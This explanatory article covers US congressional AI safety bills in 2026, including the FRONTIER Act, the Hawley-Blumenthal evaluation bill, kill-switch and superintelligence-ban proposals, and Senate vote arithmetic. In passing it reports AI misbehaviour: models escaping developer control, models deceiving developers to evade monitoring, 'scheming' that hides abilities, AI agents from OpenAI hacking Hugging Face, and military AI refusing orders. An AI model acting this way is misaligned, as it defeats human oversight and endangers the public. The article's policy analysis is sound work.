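# Bipartisan AI safety legislation in the US Congress and the concern about falling behind China

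## Why Congress has no law on frontier AI, and how one could pass

The United States has no federal law that governs how companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, though members of both parties in Congress have proposed such laws since 2023. In 2026 they wrote several bills that would require developers to assess, disclose and limit the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, but none had become law as of early December 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, while the federal government tests new models under voluntary agreements with companies. Opponents' most prominent objection to a federal law is that it would slow American companies and let Chinese ones catch up.

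### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and CAISI

Most of the bills concern *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning.

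Computation is a convenient measure because a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. But it doesn't measure what the model can do. As training methods become more efficient, a model below the threshold may match an older one above it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, has the same 10²⁶ threshold. It would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

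A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Several bills also set size thresholds so that the heaviest duties fall on the richest companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's two upper tiers, both measured over the preceding three years. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and a "very large" one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

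*Catastrophic risk* has a lower bar in the FRONTIER Act than the phrase suggests. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. (One airliner crash can exceed the first figure.) The definition is narrow in another way, since the harm has to come about by one of three routes:

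- The model gives someone help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model acts with no meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This excludes job losses, biased decisions and election deepfakes. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also covers threats to critical infrastructure and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition.

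The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government body that tests frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's page for the center, its remit includes testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and assessing the systems of foreign adversaries, so it also produces official assessments of Chinese models. CAISI cannot compel anyone to cooperate, but it has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before release, CIO Dive reported. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026).

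In November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, that it had no permanent director, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to the White House. In an executive order of September 29, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarizes, President Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and the center is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A House bill to give it a permanent basis in law would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the old initials.

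### The route of a bill

After a member introduces a bill, it goes to the committee or committees with jurisdiction over its subject. Each committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get one. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on July 23, and neither had acted on it by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

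A narrower bill can move faster. In June the Science committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The members reached agreement partly by putting off the question of money. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, which Obernolte thought insufficient. He offered but then withdrew an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million.

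A bill passes the House with a simple majority, which is 218 votes if every seat is filled and everyone votes. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where senators can prolong debate on most bills indefinitely (the filibuster) and ending it takes 60 of the 100 senators. A bill with majority support can therefore fail without a vote on the bill itself. Some budget bills are exempt, but only for provisions that directly affect spending or revenue, and most safety duties for AI companies do not.

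The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on who pays for the power infrastructure that data centers need, shows how much the Senate's 60-vote threshold matters. Despite passing the House 417 to 3, it failed in the Senate in September with 57 votes in favor and 43 against. All but four Senate Democrats opposed it, arguing that its protections were optional, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

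The Senate has a shortcut, unanimous consent, under which a bill passes without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Senators tried it twice for AI safety bills in September 2026, and a Republican objected each time:

- On September 16 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought consent for a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to install a "kill switch". Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that so open-ended a mandate could reach search engines and medical software, as Anews reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as further delay.
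- On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

Neither episode showed how much support the bill had, because a single senator can block a request for unanimous consent and there is no record of how the other 99 would have voted.

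Another way around the calendar is to attach a measure to a bill that is almost certain to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill. In 2025 Republicans tried to use it to block state AI laws and gave up, which pleased Hawley and other Republican senators who had fought an earlier version, Fox News reported. In 2026 the contest over the NDAA is about chips. House leaders of both parties support adding limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This Congress is therefore more likely to pass chip controls than any duty on frontier developers.

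The defense bill is on the agenda for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Cruz's talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on an AI safety bill stalled in late September, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck". Two weeks earlier, in Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), Kennedy called an AI bill impossible before the election and probably impossible in the lame duck as well.

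The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed dies with it. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee. Obernolte's CAISI bill would therefore need another committee vote, even though nobody on the Science committee opposed it.

A bill that passes both chambers in the same form goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

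### The count after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. In early December, a recount in Minnesota gave them their 260th House seat, the most they have held since 1993, as CNA reported in *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on December 12, with Republicans favored in both. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, counting independents who sit with them, and Republicans will hold 44. The vote counts below assume that every member votes and Democrats stay united.

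| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

House Democrats can lose 42 of their members and still pass a bill. Senate Democrats have no votes to spare, so each defection raises the number of Republicans needed by one. Democrats are far from certain to unite, because their proposals range from disclosure rules to a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

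Finding four Republican senators looks feasible, given that Hawley and Kennedy have already sponsored AI safety bills. Overriding a veto would take eleven, a quarter of the Republicans in the chamber. In the House, an override would take 30 Republicans, which is harder than it looks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 cosponsors for the FRONTIER Act from both parties together. So for practical purposes a law needs the president's signature, or at least his willingness to let it take effect unsigned.

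### Earlier attempts

Congress also failed to pass AI safety legislation when Democrats ran the Senate and both parties professed interest. In September 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal published a short framework for an AI law, under which an independent body would license companies that develop powerful general-purpose models. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, preferred to educate senators first and held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and others. The resulting report, in 2024, recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to the Florida broadcaster WFTV. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the secrecy for stalling bills on high-risk systems and election deepfakes, while Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.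 Secrecy is at best a partial explanation, since bills also died after committees had approved them in public. China was already part of the case for legislation in July 2024, when Senate committees cleared a batch of AI bills and Schumer promised they would "ensure the U.S. can out-compete the Chinese Communist Party", as Communications Daily (2024) reported. One measure from that batch, a ban by Cruz and Klobuchar on sharing nonconsensual sexual images, became law in 2025, but the bills on AI safety did not.

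Republicans, who already held the House, took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office. The Republican majorities focused on helping the industry grow. Cruz pushed to add a moratorium on state AI laws to that year's budget bill, arguing that lighter regulation would give the United States an edge over adversaries such as China. The Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. The vote showed that Republicans would not simply remove the states' rules, but it did not produce a majority for federal ones. The FRONTIER Act arrived only in July 2026, a little over three months before the election, and the Cruz-Klobuchar talks never produced an agreed text.

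### Where things stood in early December 2026

No frontier safety bill was close to a floor vote, and attention had moved to January. Schumer won re-election as the Senate Democrats' leader on December 1, and a spokeswoman had promised "comprehensive legislation", but its contents are undecided. On December 4 the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that there was no clear consensus on which core ideas could reach a final bill, and that legislators had not agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

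They have not settled who should write the bill either. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee to bring the Senate's work on AI together, an idea that Cruz said "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues noted that some incoming committee heads in the House have lobbied against a similar panel there to protect their own jurisdictions. Jurisdiction matters because a frontier AI bill can involve commerce, science, intelligence and homeland security at once, and each additional committee gives another chair the chance to delay it.

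Members keep introducing proposals. On November 10, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would require the government to review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation has more than two dozen members and a Republican among its three chairs. The FRONTIER Act may lose its bipartisan support, because Trahan has been rewriting it and Obernolte has not endorsed the changes. Cruz hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

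Any such law will need Republican votes, at least four in the Senate and many more if the president vetoes it. Republicans' most common objection is that regulation would help China.

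## What the main bills would require

The bills share the idea that a company training a frontier model should look for serious dangers and let someone outside the company check its work. They differ over who should do the checking, and more sharply over what the government may do once it learns of a danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model for weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the government test frontier models but would not give it the power to refuse a model that does badly.

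### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The text that Obernolte filed in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 runs to 74 pages. He and Trahan carved it out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had released on June 4, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A company's duties depend on its size, and each tier adds to the duties of the tier below:

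- Every frontier developer has to publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A large developer also has to register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A very large developer also has to hire an independent verification organization, a body with a government license to judge whether the company's safety practices are good enough.

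The revenue test leaves a gap because a company counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending threshold. A laboratory that has spent $20 billion and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier. A company has to report on a new model only when outsiders get access to it, so such a laboratory could train a frontier model, use it internally for years, and have no obligations to the government unless an incident occurred. A model used only internally can still escape control or carry out a cyberattack on its own.

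The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to run the system. The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the risk plans and rules for licensing the verifiers. Companies that already qualify as large would have a year after enactment to publish their plans. Independent verification would start later, because very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the under secretary licenses the first one that has room for clients. If the president signed the bill in March 2027 and the under secretary used all 180 days, no company would have to hire a verifier before about September 2028.

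### Risk plans, model reports and incidents

The risk plan, which the bill calls a "frontier AI framework", must name the thresholds at which the company would treat a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic. It must also explain how the company tests for those abilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. The company sets the thresholds, subject to the under secretary's minimum requirements. After publishing the plan, the company must follow it or face penalties, but it may loosen the plan if it publishes a justification within 30 days of any major change.

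The report on a new model covers its intended uses, the restrictions on it, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. A company may black out trade secrets or details that would endanger the public, but must send the under secretary the full version. The company can release the model as soon as it publishes the report, so the government has no guaranteed chance to object beforehand.

A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", counted from when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. The bill recognizes four kinds:

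- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the June draft allowed 15 days for ordinary incident reports, and notes that three of the four reporting triggers require no actual harm. Large developers would also send the under secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models. These summaries would be the main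 source of information about models that the public hasn't seen.

Registration is a lighter duty. A large developer would have to tell the Commerce Department who owns it, and a privately held company would have to include anyone with a stake of 5% or more. The department would publish a list of registered companies. The fine for operating a frontier model without registering would be $10,000 a day, which is small for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI.

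### Auditors and verifiers

The yearly auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own plan, even if the plan is weak. The independent verification organization judges the plan itself, along with the company's governance, monitoring and response to the risks it has found. Only very large developers must undergo this second, more demanding review.

The verifier deems mitigation acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill sets no fixed limit on the risk. On a simple expected-value reading, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage counts as a $1 billion loss, which the benefits of a popular commercial model could plausibly outweigh within a year. The under secretary's rules might be stricter, but the bill leaves it to verifiers to propose their own methods when they apply for a license.

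A verifier would have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether the response is adequate. The public would get a redacted version. The under secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

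But the company doesn't have to carry out the recommendations. The bill penalizes it for refusing access, missing a report or misrepresenting the facts, but nothing in the verification section prohibits it from openly leaving a known weakness in place. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the independent-verifier model, praised the bill but asked for tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

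The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had flagged the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the company ignored. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A careless verifier would therefore mainly risk losing its license, which gives verifiers reason to flag too much rather than too little. But companies would choose which licensed verifier to hire, so verifiers might also be lenient to win business. The bill calls for conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are.

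### The emergency order

The Commerce Secretary could use a two-stage procedure to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why there is no time. The company then has 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to rule. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest. If the company requests a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary takes the full 30 days to rule, the secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

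A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. The company could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. No court could review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose the use of its model for 45 days without any judge weighing the evidence. The secretary could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

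The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Read literally, this definition would let the secretary act as soon as the chance exists, even if the harm might be years away. Fathom evidently reads the power more narrowly, as one for catastrophes about to happen, and the ordinary meaning of "imminent" supports that reading. A court would probably have to decide whether the secretary can use the order as a routine safety tool or only as a last resort.

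The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless the secretary of commerce decides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. Such an order would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill would concentrate that power in the Commerce Department.

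Defying an emergency order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully would face up to 10 years in prison. Most other violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. The U.S. attorney general could sue to collect, and so could state attorneys general who opt in, except over emergency orders.

In an announcement carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also wanted some flaws fixed. The praise makes most sense relative to state laws, which rely mainly on disclosure, and earlier proposals in Congress, few of which combined disclosure with outside review and a power to intervene.

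### Changes since July

The bill's July text would require a company to report a loss of control, but it doesn't prescribe how to prevent one. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. In August, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's Democratic cosponsors, sought to add language on containment, the measures that keep a model inside the environment its developer has set for it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

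Trahan's November revision would widen the duty to report incidents, according to a Politico report summarized by Lau and colleagues. It would also require companies to follow disclosure rules and undergo audits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors with little help from people. The July text covers self-improvement only indirectly, through its rules on internal use. A model that makes AI research much faster doesn't in itself fit any of the bill's routes to catastrophe, which involve weapons, crime or escape. The addition matters because some of the people most worried about AI see self-improvement as the most likely way for developers to lose control.

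### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: tests without a veto

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Within 90 days, the Energy Department would have to open a program to test advanced AI systems. The department already runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to classified work.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill has no revenue test. It covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system above the computing threshold, starting when they take steps toward a training run, so a startup with no income would have the same duties as Google. Each developer must take part in the program and, on request, give the department whatever it needs for the program, which may include code, training data and model weights. The FRONTIER Act does not require companies to give the government their weights.

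The department's testers would try to break the model's safeguards at least as hard as they expect real attackers to. They would look for several kinds of "adverse AI incident", including weaponization by foreign adversaries, damage to healthy labor markets, and "scheming", in which a system hides its abilities or aims from the people in charge of it. The bill defines loss of control very broadly, to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which chatbots do every day in harmless ways. The definition only determines what the testers measure. Its breadth would be a serious problem if it triggered a penalty or a reporting deadline.

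A developer that doesn't take part can't release its system, and publishing the weights for anyone to download counts as a release. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. But a developer that takes part can release its system even if it does very badly in the tests. The department would give the company a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but would have no further authority. The bill doesn't define what taking part involves, so the department might argue that a company can't release a system before the tests finish. That probably wouldn't amount to a veto, since the bill sets no standard for passing.

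The omission is deliberate in that the sponsors designed the program to inform a later law. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing and continuous monitoring of the computers used to train AI. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. It would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not require anyone to publish test results, so the public could learn less from it than from the FRONTIER Act's model reports.

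Both bills apply to models in "interstate or foreign commerce", and neither exempts foreign companies. A Chinese developer that trained a model above the threshold and offered it to American customers would therefore have the same legal duties as an American one, but a fine would be harder to collect if the company had no American assets.

### The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, worked with Cruz and Klobuchar on a different approach, but they never published an agreed text. Most of what outsiders know comes from aides and lobbyists who described the talks in September, before the talks stalled.

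The central idea was a duty of care, which would legally require developers of the most capable models to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking these precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

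A general duty avoids one weakness of the FRONTIER Act, under which a company can meet every deadline and still leave a dangerous gap. It also doesn't go out of date when testing methods improve. But a company can't know in advance how much precaution is enough. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and without a definition, regulators or courts would decide after a dispute had begun.

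The draft would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. If the government can act before going to court, a blocked model stays off the market during the company's lawsuit unless the judge intervenes, whereas a model can stay available if the government has to persuade a judge first. Anthropic's draft bill takes the second approach and would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

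### Other proposals, from kill switches to a ban

A bill from Senate Democrats would create an AI Safety Board with access to new models 45 days before release. This would add a waiting period, which the FRONTIER Act lacks, but it would mean a delay of about six weeks for a company that would otherwise release a model as soon as it was ready. Gottheimer and Lawler's November proposal for government review before release has a similar aim. In September, they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write guidelines on how organizations should track and control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision.

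Two bills concern switching a model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down. These could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could order a shutdown under the Lieu-Moran bill, whereas Kennedy's Senate bill would leave the switch under the company's control. A switch works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but does little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded or a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

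Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development temporarily. According to WLRN, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems capable of dominating humans, for instance by overthrowing the government. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses nearly the same words about human performance, but its definition of superintelligence also requires long-term autonomy and the potential to modify itself beyond human control. A ban needs a more precise definition than a testing program does, because someone must decide which training runs are illegal before seeing the results. Casar was still promoting the ban on November 30 as the answer to Anthropic's proposal for slower development, according to Common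 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The newest proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, is closer to the FRONTIER Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline on November 19. The act would require safety plans, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs described an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That sounds close to the FRONTIER Act's test, although "immediate" may prove narrower than "present or impending". Beyer said the three were still taking advice on the wording.

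| Proposal | Sponsors' parties | Who is covered | Who tests or reviews | Who can stop a model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Both | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | The company, outside auditors and licensed verifiers | Commerce Secretary | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; up to $10 million a day, and possible prison, for defying an emergency order |
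| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Both | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | No one on safety grounds, but developers outside the program can't release | At least $1 million a day |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Both | Developers of the most advanced models | Government auditors, with the division of work unsettled | The government, subject to challenge in court | None reported |
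| SAFE AI Act outline | Both | Frontier developers | Outside reviewers | The government, in an emergency | Civil penalties |

### One dangerous model under three bills

Suppose a company finishes training a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past three years, the company has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI, which puts it in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. In the company's tests, the model gives a novice instructions for making a dangerous virus. The instructions work and aren't publicly available. The model hasn't left the company's servers, and no one has been harmed.

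Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the company would not have to report its discovery of the dangerous ability within 72 hours. No one has stolen the weights, the company still controls the model, and the model has deceived no one, so there is no critical safety incident. The company would have to follow its risk plan, including the part on deciding whether to release or use a model with a dangerous ability. Its next quarterly summary would have to mention the danger only to the extent that it comes from internal use.

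The government would more likely hear from the verifier. If the verifier had earlier found the company's safeguards acceptable and concludes that the new ability invalidates that finding, it has seven days to tell the company and the under secretary. The company then has a week to respond, and the verifier has another week to assess the response. If the verifier considers the risk imminent, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The verifier can take these steps only if it learns of the test results, which the company must show it on request but does not have to volunteer.

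The secretary could then suspend the model. If the company is keeping the model secured and unreleased, an order would be hard to justify under a narrow reading of "imminent" but may already be allowed under the literal one. If the company decides to release the model, it must publish its risk assessment by the time of release, and the secretary could halt access as soon as officials understood the danger. If the release is open-weight, even an order issued the same day would not affect copies already downloaded.

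A company in the lowest tier would have no verifier, risk plan or quarterly summary. The government might not learn of the virus instructions until release day, unless something went wrong earlier.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a company's duties would begin before it trained a model, and the Energy Department might already have asked for the weights by the time the company discovered a dangerous ability. The company wouldn't have to disclose the discovery unless the department requested the information, but expert testers could well find the ability themselves. They would describe it in a report to the company and recommend safeguards. The company could ignore the advice and release the model without breaking this law, provided it had taken part in the department's testing program and supplied everything the department wanted. If it had refused to cooperate, releasing even a harmless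 model would cost it at least $1 million a day.

The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft would require an AI company to take reasonable precautions from the outset. Releasing a model that the company knew could help a novice make a dangerous virus would be hard to defend as reasonable. The Commerce Secretary could ask for proof and send auditors. If they confirmed the danger, the government could block the release, and the company could go to court. The September accounts of the draft mention no deadline for reporting a dangerous discovery, so the government might not learn of one unless it knew what to ask about.

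Moran's narrower AI Incident Reporting Act would address that problem directly. Commerce would designate models with sufficiently dangerous abilities, and their developers would have to report serious biological risks, among other dangers, within seven days of discovering them, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. For the gravest reports, including evidence that a model can improve itself, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders. The company in the example would have to report its discovery within a week, while the FRONTIER Act might not require it to tell anyone until much later. But Moran's bill only requires reporting, so the company would still make the decision about release.

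## How Republicans and Democrats come to sponsor the same bill

Members can sponsor the same AI safety bill while disagreeing about the problem. Among Republicans, Hawley distrusts large technology companies, Cruz worries about nuclear and biological weapons, and Obernolte wants developers to have a single set of national rules. Their Democratic partners mostly talk about protecting the public and checking what companies claim. Sponsors write their bills so that members with any of these concerns can support them. In the summer and fall of 2026, alarming news made more members willing to sponsor them.

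### What each sponsor wants

Members of both parties were anxious about AI before the summer. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time. But their colleagues had different worries about military AI. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised concerns about the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. It would be hard to write a bill on the subject that satisfied both of them.

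Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal both distrust AI companies. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley said the risks of Big Tech's AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". He introduced the evaluation bill while the White House was warning that regulation could hurt the United States in its competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). On another bill, which would let people sue over harm from AI products, Hawley compared AI developers to the maker of a defective toy car. In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

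Cruz approaches AI safety as a national security issue. He has fought for years against AI rules he considers burdensome, but in September he said he was working with Klobuchar and Thune to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Thune argued that Congress could guard against the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race".

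Rep. Jay Obernolte treats a federal law partly as a way to have fewer rules. His announcement *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents a uniform national standard as the alternative to a patchwork of state regulations, and in it he promises developers "clear rules of the road". A Republican who dislikes regulation can therefore support the bill because it would replace state rules. Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the bill's Republican cosponsors, raised the concern about China when she backed the June draft. In Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), she warned that the country could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws.

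Trahan also favors a single standard, but she emphasizes independent oversight and the public's right to be confident that companies are developing powerful models responsibly. The Trump administration gave her another reason in June, when it used export controls to restrict access to new Anthropic models. Trahan objected that officials were choosing who could use them with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Four House members from both parties wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for the legal basis. Members can agree that Congress should set the rules even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

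The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act outline give different reasons for supporting it. Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself", according to her office. Her Republican partner, Maloy, wants developers to show that "they've done their homework" and wants Utah to remain free to set its own safeguards. Maloy's position on state regulation is closer to Jacobs's than to Obernolte's.

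Members' public statements show which arguments they expect to work, and those may not be their real motives, but their other actions make some of the statements more credible. Hawley has also sponsored bills targeting AI companies over copyright and children's use of chatbots, and the draft Obernolte released in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

### Writing a bill that both parties can sign

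Limiting a bill to catastrophic risk removes many of the subjects that divide the parties. The FRONTIER Act, for example, does not try to settle what chatbots may tell children or who pays for data centers. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, and he thought Congress could move quickly on those measures.

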